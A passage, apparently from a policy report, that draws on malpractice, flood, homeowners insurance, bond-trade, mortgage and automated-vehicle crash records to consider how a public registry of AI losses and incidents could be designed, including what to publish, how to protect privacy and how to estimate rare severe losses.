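This is strong evidence against a sudden surge in payments, but weaker evidence that insurers had no reason to raise prices. Closed claims concern injuries from years earlier, while a premium must cover claims that patients haven't yet made. Insurers might also have expected awards to rise, or earned less on their investments. The database also omitted hospitals and other providers that insured themselves. Even with these gaps, outsiders could use it to test the argument that losses were rising, which had already helped to change state law. But the study appeared two years after the legislature acted, so publishing the data was not enough to get lawmakers the analysis in time.

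The Texas records also showed that jury awards are a poor guide to what plaintiffs receive. Hyman, Black and colleagues (2007), in *Do Defendants Pay What Juries Award?*, matched verdicts to later payments. Three-quarters of the winning plaintiffs in their sample received less than the jury's award plus interest. When that total exceeded $2.5 million, 98 per cent received less, and the average reduction was 56 per cent. The limits on doctors' insurance policies explained more of this gap than any other factor.

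A record of AI lawsuits that listed only verdicts would therefore overstate what insurers pay, especially in the largest cases. When a case reaches a verdict, the claims table should list the award alongside the payment and the policy limit, so that analysts can see how much of the award went unpaid.

### The National Practitioner Data Bank

The federal government keeps a different record of malpractice, the National Practitioner Data Bank. Congress created it in 1986 so that doctors with a history of malpractice or discipline could not hide it by moving to another state. Insurers must report the malpractice payments they make on a doctor's behalf, and hospitals must check the data bank when they take on a doctor. The public can't look up a doctor by name, but the Health Resources and Services Administration, which runs the data bank, publishes a file of individual reports with names removed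 and some details grouped into ranges.

Unlike the flood file, the public malpractice file gives each practitioner a code that links all of that person's reports. In *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims*, Studdert, Bismark and colleagues (2016) used the data bank and found that about 1 per cent of all doctors accounted for 32 per cent of paid claims between 2005 and 2014. They could not have measured that concentration without a way to link each doctor's claims.

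The links also make it easier to recognize a doctor. In 2011 Alan Bavley, a reporter at the *Kansas City Star*, compared the public file with court records and identified the entries of a Kansas neurosurgeon who had been sued many times. The agency warned Bavley that he could be fined for publishing confidential information, and it took the file offline in September. Journalists' associations and Senator Charles Grassley protested, pointing out that the file had been public for years and that reporters had used it to expose failures by state medical boards.

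The agency restored the file in November 2011 under new conditions that required users to agree not to identify any individual, even by combining the file with other sources. Researchers who wanted only statistics lost little, but journalists objected that the agency was restricting what they could do with public information. The rule also relies on users keeping to the agreement, because the links and the court records that made the match possible still exist. Formal privacy methods are designed to limit what anyone could learn from such a match, regardless of what they have agreed to.

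Doctors and their lawyers have also found ways to keep payments out of the data bank. In the best known, the *corporate shield*, a patient who has sued both a doctor and a hospital agrees to drop the doctor from the case before the settlement. The hospital pays, the settlement names only the hospital, and nobody has to report the doctor. In 1993 a federal appeals court also ruled that doctors need not report claims they pay out of their own pockets. Because the data bank doesn't record these payments, they are hard to count.

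The Texas system was less exposed to the corporate shield because insurers reported the claim itself, whichever defendant it named. An AI reporting law could face the same choice between tracking claims and tracking named defendants. Suppose a customer sues both a distributor and its model provider over a faulty payment agent, and the distributor settles alone. If the law required reports only on companies named in the settlement, nothing would be reported about the provider. If insurers had to report every AI claim and the model involved, the claim would be counted whichever companies the settlement named.

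### Homeowners insurance by ZIP code

Governments had clear authority to collect the flood and malpractice records. The US Treasury had much more trouble with homeowners insurance, which private companies sell and state governments regulate. In October 2022 its Federal Insurance Office announced a plan to collect data on premiums, cancellations and refusals to renew in each ZIP code, to see where climate change might disrupt the supply of insurance.

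Insurers said the request would be a heavy burden, and House Republicans introduced a bill to abolish the office. By March 2024, Insurance Journal reports, the Treasury had permission to collect the data itself but chose to get them from state regulators, who could compel insurers to answer and fine those that refused. The regulators' association planned to collect more than 70 items at the ZIP-code level over five years, from insurers with more than 80 per cent of the property market. A Treasury official said this would yield more data than the office could have gathered alone, although the office already collects terrorism insurance data directly from insurers.

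The compromise left the states considerable control over what others would see. Officials had not yet decided whether to publish the data. The consumer group Public Citizen warned that selective disclosure could leave the government with incomplete information and wanted regular updates from every state.

In January 2025, the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office published *Analyses of U.S. Homeowners Insurance Markets, 2018–2022*, which reported that owners in the riskiest fifth of ZIP codes paid average premiums of $2,321, 82 per cent more than owners in the safest fifth. The office also released figures for individual ZIP codes. These show where insurance is expensive or hard to keep, but they can't support the kind of tail analysis that researchers performed on flood claims, because totals don't show the size of individual losses and five years is too short to include many rare disasters.

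### What carries over to AI

The flood release benefited from having a single public insurer. FEMA already owned the records, and nearly every claim arose under the same standard policy. AI losses are spread across many private insurers and several kinds of policy, so no agency could release them from its own files. Texas is a better model because its regulator required private insurers to report each claim in a common format. The Treasury's experience suggests that a federal office that tried to do this for AI without the states would meet strong resistance.

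Floods are also easier to recognize and group than AI failures. An adjuster can see that water entered a house, and can usually tell from the date and place which storm caused the damage. The losses from one AI fault may share no date or place, so an AI record would need event codes from the start, whereas FEMA could add flood names later.

In the flood data, usefulness and privacy conflict mainly over location, because modellers most need the exact address, which would also most clearly identify the owner. This conflict may be easier to resolve for AI. Thousands of firms can use the same model version, so a government could publish the exact version and group the firms by size and industry. This would not work for a system that only one firm uses, and reporters could still match a large loss to a lawsuit, as Bavley did.

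The length of the insurance record would be the hardest feature to reproduce for AI. The tail estimates for Texas and Florida rest on almost half a century of claims, and the Texas malpractice study covered 14 years. Flood risk changed over those decades as people built on the coast and the climate warmed, but water still damages a wooden house in much the same way. An AI agent from 2026, however, may have little in common with one from 2030. Old AI claims could still show how losses spread from one firm to others, or how long faults go unnoticed, even after the failure rates are out of date.

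Governments can keep exposure records now, without waiting for decades of losses. FEMA lacks such records for the years before 2009.

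## What happened when regulators published bond trades and mortgage records?

Unlike FEMA, which released its flood records all at once, American regulators published corporate bond trades in stages, starting in 2002. Economists could therefore compare bonds whose trades were public with similar bonds whose trades were still secret. Trading costs fell, but the effect on trading volume is less clear. The country's mortgage records are older and don't allow such a comparison, but they show how a regulator decided, field by field, what to make public.

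### What the bond system publishes

Companies borrow by issuing bonds, which investors mostly trade with dealers instead of on an exchange. A dealer buys at one price and sells at a higher one, and the difference, the *spread*, is the investor's main trading cost. Before 2002, an investor who wanted a price had to ask dealers for quotes or get an estimate from a data vendor (Asquith, Covert and Pathak, 2013, *The Effects of Mandatory Transparency in Financial Market Design*).

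The Trade Reporting and Compliance Engine (TRACE) changed this in July 2002. It belongs to FINRA, an industry body (called NASD until 2007) that regulates securities dealers and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Dealers must report the bond, time, price and amount of each trade, whether they bought or sold, and who was on the other side. The public sees the time, price, yield and volume, but not the dealers' names.

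The public record also omits the exact size of large trades. According to FINRA's *TRACE Reporting Timeframes*, the cap is $5 million for investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider relatively safe, and $1 million for riskier bonds. If a dealer sells $8 million of a risky bond, the public sees the price and "1MM+". The cap protects a dealer who has just bought a large block and needs to resell it, since buyers who knew its size could bargain harder. The cap withholds a lot of information, because trades of $1 million or more made up about 90 per cent of the volume that Asquith and colleagues studied. But daily reports include the uncapped total volume, and FINRA releases the exact size of each trade after six months.

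FINRA's *TRACE Overview* says that more than 80 per cent of trades in corporate and government agency bonds are available within five minutes. Dealers had 75 minutes to report a trade in 2002 and have had 15 minutes since 2005. The SEC (2024) approved shorter deadlines, but in September 2025 it agreed to keep the 15-minute limit and rescinded the planned limits of one, five and ten minutes, according to PolicyRisk's *FINRA Keeps 15-Min Deadline for Bond Trade Reports*.

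When two dealers trade with each other, both must report the trade. FINRA compares the two reports to find any that are late, inaccurate or missing, according to its *TRACE Corporate Bonds Interactive Report Card*. Even an accurately reported price may not match the market, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2021), because the parties agreed part of the price earlier in the day or because the bond was one of many in a single deal. An advisory committee wanted dealers to flag both kinds of trade. AI claims would need a similar flag when a company settles several claims for one sum.

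### Publishing in stages

Dealers warned that publishing trades would hurt the market for rarely traded bonds. They argued that if spreads shrank, they could no longer afford to hold such bonds in stock. Regulators therefore began by publishing trades in the bonds that seemed least at risk.

| Start | Bonds whose trades became public | Number |
|---|---|---|
| July 2002 (Phase 1) | Investment-grade issues of $1 billion or more, and 50 riskier bonds | About 520 in total |
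| March 2003 (Phase 2) | Issues of $100 million or more rated A− or higher, then 120 bonds rated BBB in April | About 4,650 in total |
| October 2004 (Phase 3A) | Most other bonds, mainly small issues | 9,558 more |
| February 2005 (Phase 3B) | Mainly high-yield bonds, which have low credit ratings | 3,016 more |

In the last phase, FINRA delayed publishing some trades above $1 million in bonds that traded less than once a day on average. The delay was two or four business days, depending on the bond's rating. FINRA ended these delays in January 2006.

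FINRA collected trade reports on all corporate bonds from the first day, including bonds whose trades it did not yet publish, and released the withheld records to researchers in 2010. Researchers needed those records to compare the two groups of bonds properly. For Phase 1, collection and publication began on the same day, so TRACE has no record of the market beforehand, and the effect of that phase is still uncertain.

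The 120 BBB bonds were part of an experiment that NASD had commissioned independent economists to design. The economists, Goldstein, Hotchkiss and Sirri, reported the results in *Transparency and Liquidity* (2006). They formed 90 pairs of bonds, matched on industry, trading activity, age and time to maturity, and randomly chose one bond from each pair. NASD began publishing the chosen bonds' trades on 14 April 2003 but kept their partners' trades secret. The other 30 bonds were thinly traded, and the economists compared them with a larger group of similar bonds.

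The estimate is a *difference in differences*:

effect = change in the published bonds − change in the unpublished bonds

Suppose the cost of trading $100 of bonds falls from $1.50 to $1.00 in the group whose trades are published and from $1.50 to $1.30 in the other group. Something else in the market probably caused the 20-cent fall in the second group, so only 30 cents of the first group's fall is attributed to publication.

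### Lower trading costs

Small investors had the most to gain from publication. Goldstein and colleagues first measured what a dealer earned by buying a BBB bond from one customer and selling it to another within a day. The average was $2.35 per $100 on trades of up to $10,000, compared with 50 cents on trades of $1 million or more.

Trading costs fell in both groups of the experiment, but they fell further for bonds whose trades became public. For trades of roughly $100,000 to $250,000, the extra fall was 22 or 38 cents per $100, depending on the method. That saves $440 or $760 on a $200,000 trade. Publication made no clear difference to costs for the largest trades or for the 30 thinly traded bonds. Trading did not increase in either case.

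Edwards, Harris and Piwowar (2004), in *Corporate Bond Market Transparency and Transaction Costs*, looked at a much wider set of 16,746 bonds. Using every usable trade from 2003, they estimated that publication cut customers' costs by about five cents per $100. Investors had traded about $2 trillion that year in bonds whose prices were not public, so publishing them all might save

0.0005 × $2 trillion = $1 billion a year

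They considered this a minimum, partly because many investors had not yet learned to use the data. The final version, *Corporate Bond Market Transaction Costs and Transparency* (Edwards, Harris and Piwowar, 2007), extended the sample to January 2005 and again found that costs dropped when publication began. All three economists had worked for the SEC, which had pressed for publication, but Goldstein's randomised experiment also suggests that publication lowered costs.

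In *Market Transparency, Liquidity Externalities, and Institutional Trading Costs in Corporate Bonds*, Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman (2005) estimated a much larger effect. Using insurance companies' trades from before and after July 2002, they found that trading costs fell by about 50 per cent for bonds covered by the first phase and by 20 per cent for bonds it did not cover. They attribute the second fall to a spillover, since investors can use the published price of one bond to judge the price of a similar one. They also found that large dealers lost market share.

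If publishing trades in some bonds also lowered costs for unpublished bonds, comparing the two groups understates the benefit. But a before-and-after study can't easily separate this spillover from a general fall in costs. Asquith and colleagues applied their own method to similar insurance data and found no evidence that the first phase of publication affected trading or costs, though they warned that insurers' trades don't represent the whole market.

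The paper's main results, from a 2019 revision, cover the later phases. In a *round trip*, a dealer buys and then sells the same amount of a bond. Publication cut the cost of a round trip by $241, or 18.5 per cent, and by $924, or 22.9 per cent, for the high-yield bonds in the last phase. These estimates changed little with different comparison groups.

The researchers put the total saving at about $605 million a year. They treated the 22.6 million trades in the data as 11.3 million round trips, multiplied by a saving of $241 per round trip, and divided by four and a half years. Only about 35 per cent of trades belonged to a round trip the researchers could observe, so most of the total is extrapolated. A calculation that allows for differences between phases gives $538 million. Much of this money moved from dealers to their customers, which helps explain why dealers did not publish the prices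 voluntarily.

### Did trading dry up?

The original 2013 version of the paper reported a worrying side effect in the last phase, a 41.3 per cent fall in trading volume relative to the size of the bond issue. The 2019 revision, which uses a newer release of the data, finds no significant change in that measure for the same bonds. It reports instead that the *number* of trades fell by 71.1 per cent, mostly because there were fewer trades under $100,000, which are typical of the small investors TRACE was supposed to attract.

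The 71.1 per cent figure is weaker than it sounds. High-yield bonds averaged 0.332 trades a day in the 90 days before publication and 0.315 in the 90 days after, a fall of only 5 per cent. The estimated effect was a fall of 0.236, so trading in the comparison bonds must have risen by about

0.236 − 0.017 ≈ 0.22 trades a day

The comparison group included the very large Phase 1 bonds, which traded about 15 times a day. An extra 0.22 trades a day is a small change for such a bond but two-thirds of a high-yield bond's normal activity. When Asquith and colleagues left out the Phase 1 bonds, the estimated fall shrank to 0.001 trades a day. The effect remained in two other checks, one of which matched bonds on size and age, but both kept Phase 1 bonds in the comparison.

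There is good evidence that publishing bond trades made trading cheaper, but only weak evidence that it reduced trading. The lower costs did not bring the hoped-for increase in trading in either the experiment or the later phases.

Dealers may have cut back in ways that trade counts don't show. *Transparency and the Corporate Bond Market*, by Bessembinder and Maxwell, concludes that costs fell, but so did the quality and quantity of dealers' services. Almost all the dealers they surveyed thought trading had become harder.

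More recent evidence from Europe is less favourable to publication. Meli, Todorova and Diaz (2024), in *Rethinking Transparency*, find that publishing trades raised the cost of trading European corporate bonds and led dealers to look for a buyer before agreeing to a trade, when they might otherwise have bought the bond themselves. All three work for Barclays, a dealer with an interest in the question, but their explanation is plausible. They argue that publication does most harm when bonds are expensive to hold and dealers have little reason to fear that a customer knows more than they do. If so, the effect could differ between markets and periods.

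*The Effect of Market Transparency on Corporate Disclosure* finds that companies gave investors more guidance, especially about bad news, once TRACE made trades in their bonds public. The result also held for the randomly chosen bonds from 2003. If AI claims were public, deployers might similarly have less reason to keep quiet about failures, because outsiders would already know that something had gone wrong.

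### Mortgage records, field by field

Congress passed the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) in 1975, amid complaints that banks were refusing to lend in some city neighborhoods. Since the early 1990s, the public has been able to see a record of each mortgage application, including those that lenders refused, with the applicant's race, sex and income. Anyone can therefore calculate a lender's refusal rate, which would be impossible with records of completed loans alone.

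The public file showed that lenders refused Black and Hispanic applicants much more often than white ones, which soon caused an argument. The file did not include credit histories, so nobody could tell how much of the gap was due to discrimination. To find out, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston collected the missing details, which were confidential, from lenders in their area. *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Tootell and colleagues, 1996) found that these details explained much of the gap but not all of it.

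Lenders began collecting many more fields in 2018, including credit scores. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which had taken over the rules from the Federal Reserve, then had to choose which ones to publish. It settled the matter in a policy of December 2018, using a *balancing test*. The CFPB would change or withhold a field if publishing it put applicants' privacy at risk and the benefit to the public, given the purposes of the Act, did not justify that risk. An invented loan shows the result:

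| Field | What the lender reports | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Lender | Name | Name |
| Location | Street address | Census tract |
| Application and decision dates | 4 March and 19 April 2024 | 2024 |
| Loan amount | $243,600 | $245,000 |
| Property value | $304,500 | $305,000 |
| Applicant's age | 37 | 35–44 |
| Applicant's income | $86,000 | $86,000 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 41 per cent | 41 per cent |
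| Credit score | 712 | Withheld |

The CFPB replaces each loan amount and property value with the midpoint of a $10,000 range. County property records often show the exact loan amount alongside the borrower's name, so publishing the exact figure would make it easy to match a mortgage record to a borrower.

The CFPB publishes exact debt-to-income ratios from 36 to just under 50 per cent, where small differences often determine whether a lender approves a loan, and only ranges for ratios outside that band. If this borrower's ratio had been 31 per cent, the public would see only "30 to under 36".

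A lender accused of discrimination can reply that its rejected applicants had poor credit. Outsiders can't check this because the public file omits credit scores, but regulators can because they see the full record.

### Choices for AI records

TRACE identifies the bond without revealing the dealer, whereas HMDA data name the lender and withhold the customer's identity. An AI record modeled on TRACE would name the model version and give each deployer only an anonymous code. FINRA added anonymous dealer codes to its research data in 2017, and Asquith and colleagues needed them to match a dealer's purchase of a bond with its later sale.

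Capping published sizes would do much more damage to AI records than to bond records. The price of an $8 million trade is informative even if its size is hidden, but a cap on published losses would hide the size of the largest losses, as policy limits already do in insurance claims data.

Ranges of equal width, like the CFPB's, suit mortgages because most loans are of broadly similar size, but AI losses vary too much for them. A $10,000 range is coarse for a $15,000 loss and reveals a $60 million loss almost exactly. Ranges that double in width, such as $1 million to $2 million and $2 million to $4 million, would work better. Fourteen of these would cover losses from $1 million to $16 billion. If the tail index is 1, as in the earlier example, using such ranges instead of exact amounts widens the margin of error on the index by only about 2 per cent.

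The right delay depends on who needs the data. Firms that run a faulty model need to know within hours or days which version is affected, but they don't need the final loss. Someone estimating the risk of extreme losses needs accurate amounts and can wait months for them. A regulator could follow TRACE by publishing a basic record quickly and adding the sensitive amounts later. For a security flaw, even the first notice might have to wait until the provider has fixed it.

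A phased release could also test whether publication is worthwhile. A regulator might collect AI claims from all insurers for a year, pair similar industries, and publish the claims of one industry in each pair, chosen at random. It could then compare premiums and the numbers of new insurers and reported incidents. The comparison would be less reliable if insurers used published claims from hospitals to price coverage for the same model in banks. There would also be far fewer industries to compare than there were bonds. The 30 thinly traded bonds, for which publication made no measurable difference, may be the closest match to a new market with few claims.

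Such a trial could not show whether publication improves forecasts of catastrophe, and neither TRACE nor HMDA has tested this. The bond studies measured average trading costs, mostly over a few months, in a market with millions of trades. HMDA covered most American mortgages in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, but lenders don't report whether borrowers later repay. Outsiders could see risky lending grow, but they had no loss data in HMDA to estimate how bad the defaults might be.

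## What have published automated-vehicle crash reports made possible?

US crash reports for automated vehicles are the main case in which a government publishes a separate record of each incident involving a deployed AI system. The reports don't show how far the vehicles drove, but the robotaxi company Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage. Together, the two sources provide good evidence that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. They are much weaker evidence about deaths, and weaker still about a software fault that could affect a whole fleet at once.

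### What companies must report

In June 2021 the US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued a Standing General Order on crash reporting, mainly to learn of safety defects early enough to investigate them and seek recalls. The order covers two technologies. An *automated driving system*, as in a driverless taxi, does all the driving, at least in certain places and conditions. *Level 2 driver assistance*, such as Ford's BlueCruise, steers and controls speed, but a human must watch the road and be ready to take over.

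Only the manufacturers and operators that the order names have to report. There were 106 of them in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). They must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash meets one of these conditions:

| Result of the crash | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
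| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report | Within 5 days |
| Other property damage | No report | By the 15th of the next month, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the car hit something, or no other vehicle was involved |

The deadlines start on the day the company learns of the crash, which may be long after it happened. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

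NHTSA publishes the reports in a file it updates monthly. Each row names the company and the vehicle's make and model, and describes the road, what the vehicle hit and how the crash happened. NHTSA removes personal information and the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number, and gives only the month of the crash.

Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold three fields as confidential business information: the version of the automation system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that nearly all the descriptions reviewed had redactions and that some were blank. IIHS is a research group that car insurers fund.

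### How the rules have changed

The first public release, in June 2022, covered 392 driver-assistance crashes, according to NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022), and 130 crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems. NHTSA amended the order in August 2021, April 2023 and April 2025.

The 2025 amendment, which took effect that June, made the largest cuts to the reporting requirements. NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five, and raised the property-damage threshold for reporting automated-driving crashes from any amount to $1,000. It stopped requiring reports on driver-assistance crashes in which the only serious consequence was a tow, and no longer required two companies to report the same crash unless they had different information. NHTSA estimates that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports, down from 31,319.

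These changes make it hard to compare crash counts from before and after June 2025. The effect could be large, since Teoh and colleagues judged 78 per cent of the earlier automated-driving crashes too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police.

In May 2026 NHTSA asked the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal paperwork, to approve the order for another three years. NHTSA also plans to make the order a permanent regulation. It refused requests to collect mileage and near misses, which it said would add to companies' work. NHTSA views the order as an "early-warning mechanism" for defects, and the agency can ask for mileage when it investigates a particular company. This policy is reasonable for finding defects, but it leaves out the two kinds of data outsiders would most need to estimate rare, severe losses.

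### Why the counts can't rank companies

Tesla reported 2,439 driver-assistance crashes between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85 per cent of the total. One other carmaker reported 99, another 60, and 17 more reported 31 or fewer each. These figures come from *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't regulate carmakers.

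Tesla's total does not show that its system is the most dangerous. NHTSA doesn't collect the number of vehicles each company has on the road or the miles they drive, and when it first released the data it warned that they "cannot be used to compare the safety of manufacturers". Companies also differ greatly in how well they can detect crashes. Tesla learned of 83 per cent of its reported crashes from data its cars sent to the company, while other carmakers often have to wait until a customer complains.

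A company can at first miss even fatal crashes involving its vehicles, as Ford did twice in 2024. On 24 February a Ford Mustang Mach-E in BlueCruise mode hit a stationary car on a highway in San Antonio, Texas, and killed that car's driver. Ford learned of the crash nearly two weeks later from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. On 3 March another Mach-E in the same mode hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia and killed their drivers. Ford learned of that crash about a month later, when NTSB investigators asked it for information.

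Ford's cars sent it data about how drivers used BlueCruise, but not about whether an airbag had deployed. The car in the Philadelphia crash called emergency services automatically, but the crash data it sent to Ford did not show whether BlueCruise was on. Ford had filed only 17 driver-assistance reports by May 2024, and only one began with data from a vehicle. The NTSB concluded that the federal database probably misses many driver-assistance crashes. It recommended that new cars with driver-assistance systems automatically notify the manufacturer of any reportable crash.

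According to WardsAuto, Ford replied that alcohol had played a part in both crashes and that the NTSB had found no defects in BlueCruise. Alcohol doesn't explain why Ford learned of the crashes so late, though it may help explain the crashes themselves.

Mileage data alone would not make driver-assistance crash counts comparable, because carmakers would still learn of different shares of their crashes. If one learned of 90% and another of 5%, the first system would appear 18 times as dangerous per mile even if the two were equally safe. Driverless taxis largely avoid this problem because they have many sensors and send detailed data to the company. A model provider whose customers run AI agents on their own systems is probably closer to Ford's position.

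### Where outsiders get the mileage

Waymo's published data come closest to the linked tables that an AI incident record would need. Waymo (2025) released one file with its driverless miles in each location and another that lists its crashes by federal report number. Anyone can match these crashes to NHTSA's records and divide the number of crashes by the miles to get a crash rate. By the end of June 2026, the miles Waymo reported for its five main areas totaled 271 million.

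Other operators publish little or no mileage. Teoh and colleagues identified 41 crashes of driverless cars from Cruise, a former Waymo competitor, that a person might have reported to the police, but without enough mileage data they could not tell whether 41 was a lot. A larger share of Cruise's crashes than of Waymo's were serious enough to report (35 per cent against 18 per cent). These shares don't show which company crashed more often per mile, because a company can have a high share of serious crashes simply by having few minor ones.

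Researchers sometimes combine incident counts with mileage from another source to estimate a rate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided the number of vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database by the 23.4 million automated miles that companies drove in California between December 2020 and November 2024. The number of incidents trended slightly upward and the rate per mile slightly downward, but neither trend was statistically significant. The average rate was 1.67 incidents per million miles, but the incidents came from several jurisdictions and the miles only from California, so this is not really the crash rate of any group of cars.

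*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers, which does not require mileage data. Such a comparison can show what kinds of crashes a system is relatively good or bad at avoiding, but not whether it is safe overall. In the IIHS data, for example, being hit from behind in a two-vehicle crash accounts for 20 per cent of Waymo's crashes and 11 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's share is higher even though its cars were hit from behind 40 per cent less often per mile, because other types of crash fell even further.

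### Waymo against human drivers

Teoh and colleagues released their study in July 2026 as a preprint, so it has not yet passed peer review. They began with 1,692 federal reports on automated-driving crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 crashes. They then excluded 241, mostly because the crash happened off public roads, a human was driving, or the event did not qualify as a crash. One excluded report described a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

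The remaining 736 crashes still could not be compared with police records, because people often don't call the police about minor damage such as a scratched bumper. The researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

For the human benchmark, they used police-reported crashes in the urban areas of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and mileage from the Federal Highway Administration. They left out interstates and freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time. The rates were

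64 ÷ 49.96 million miles ≈ 1.28 per million miles for Waymo

901,525 ÷ 221,992 million miles ≈ 4.06 per million miles for human drivers

The ratio is about 0.32, so Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio is 0.25 to 0.40. It allows for the chance variation in a count of 64 crashes but not for mistakes in deciding which crashes to count, and that decision matters a great deal. The study's own figures give these results for Waymo's driverless cars:

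| Crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported crashes on public roads | 372 | 7.4 | 83 per cent higher |
| Police report likely or possible | 64 | 1.28 | 68 per cent lower |
| Police report likely | 25 | 0.50 | 88 per cent lower |

The first comparison is unfair to Waymo because it compares nearly every bump the company reported with only the human crashes that reached the police. But someone who downloaded the federal file and divided by Waymo's miles, without reading the descriptions, would get a similar figure. The researchers chose the middle row to be cautious. Their judgments also fit the reports' information on police involvement, which appeared in 68 per cent of the crashes they marked "yes", 42 per cent of those marked "maybe" and 16 per cent of those marked "no".

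Waymo supplied its own mileage, which can't be checked against the federal reports. However, its true crash rate would be as high as the human one only if it had overstated its miles more than threefold. Waymo drove more than half its miles in Phoenix, where human drivers crash most often, but this doesn't explain its lower rate. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's miles in each city still leaves Waymo's rate 67 per cent lower. The advantage was smaller in San Francisco, at 35 per cent. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human one, but it had only two crashes there.

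The evidence is much thinner for some types of crash:

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate ÷ human rate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side impact or angled collision | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Hit from behind (two vehicles) | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Hit another car from behind (two vehicles) | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| One vehicle only | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06–0.40 |
| Cyclist involved | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |
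| Pedestrian involved | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |

Waymo's cars clearly hit other cars from behind less often than human drivers do. The cyclist figure could mean that they are much safer than human drivers around cyclists or much more dangerous. Injuries fell partly because nearly half the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside.

The latest peer-reviewed comparison, by Waymo's own researchers, is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It covers 56.7 million driverless miles and 11 groups of crash types. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the federal reports and matched the human benchmark to the same locations, road types and vehicle types. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, Waymo had 96 per cent fewer crashes between vehicles at intersections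 than the human benchmark, 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes and 85 per cent fewer serious injuries.

Waymo's study and the IIHS study agree in direction, but both use the federal crash reports and Waymo's mileage. Insurance claims offer a check on the crash reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a comparison of liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property-damage claims were 88 per cent less frequent than for human drivers, and injury claims were 92 per cent less frequent. Compared with recent car models with modern safety features, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. Liability claims mostly concern crashes that someone blames on the insured car. It therefore makes sense that the reductions are larger than in the crash studies, since Teoh and colleagues thought Waymo's cars were the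 main cause, or might have been, in only 10 of their 64 crashes.

### Deaths and faulty software

Fifty million miles were enough to compare ordinary crashes but not fatal ones. The human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one every 45 million miles. Waymo had none in 50 million miles. At the human rate it would have had 1.1 on average, and the chance of having none would have been

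e^(−1.1) ≈ 0.33

A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would therefore have had no fatal crashes one time in three. By the rule of three described earlier, Waymo's record rules out only rates above one fatal crash every 17 million miles, which is 2.7 times the human rate. Showing that Waymo's rate was below the human rate would have taken about 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

Waymo has since passed that distance, but not by enough to measure the death rate well. Over 271 million miles, there would be about six fatal crashes at the human rate and about three at half that rate. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer about 15 per cent of the time, so a real halving of the death rate could easily go unproven. More common outcomes are easier to measure. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death than its benchmark predicts, a 95 per cent reduction,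 which implies about three such crashes instead of 58.

More miles of data would help less in estimating the risk of a software fault that affected every car. In the first half of 2026, Waymo's fleet drove roughly half a million miles a day in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. If an update multiplied the crash rate by 100, it would cause as many police-reportable crashes in one day as the IIHS study found in 50 million miles. For this kind of fault, the rule of three applies to the number of updates rather than miles, so 60 updates without a disaster would rule out only a disaster risk above about 5 per cent per update.

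Outsiders would struggle to spot a smaller fault of this kind in the federal file, because companies may withhold the software version and NHTSA removes the day of the crash. If a bad update caused ten extra crashes in the second week of a month, an outsider might notice more crashes that month but could not link them to the update.

### What manufacturers and safety groups want

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the main trade group for carmakers, wants NHTSA to collect less data. It argues that the reports are of limited use because nobody has adjusted them for the number of vehicles or miles driven. That criticism is correct, but the alliance's recommended changes don't include reporting mileage. It would prefer a single national system to replace state and local reporting rules.

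The alliance also says that NHTSA underestimates the work. NHTSA allows two hours for each report, but companies must also check crashes that turn out not to need one. Under a separate early-warning rule, manufacturers reported about 18,000 injury, death and property-damage claims a year to NHTSA between 2018 and 2022. Checking each one for only 15 minutes would take 4,500 hours, nearly a quarter of NHTSA's estimate for the whole program. The work will also grow, because roughly half of new vehicles in the 2025 model year had hands-on steering assistance combined with automatic speed control.

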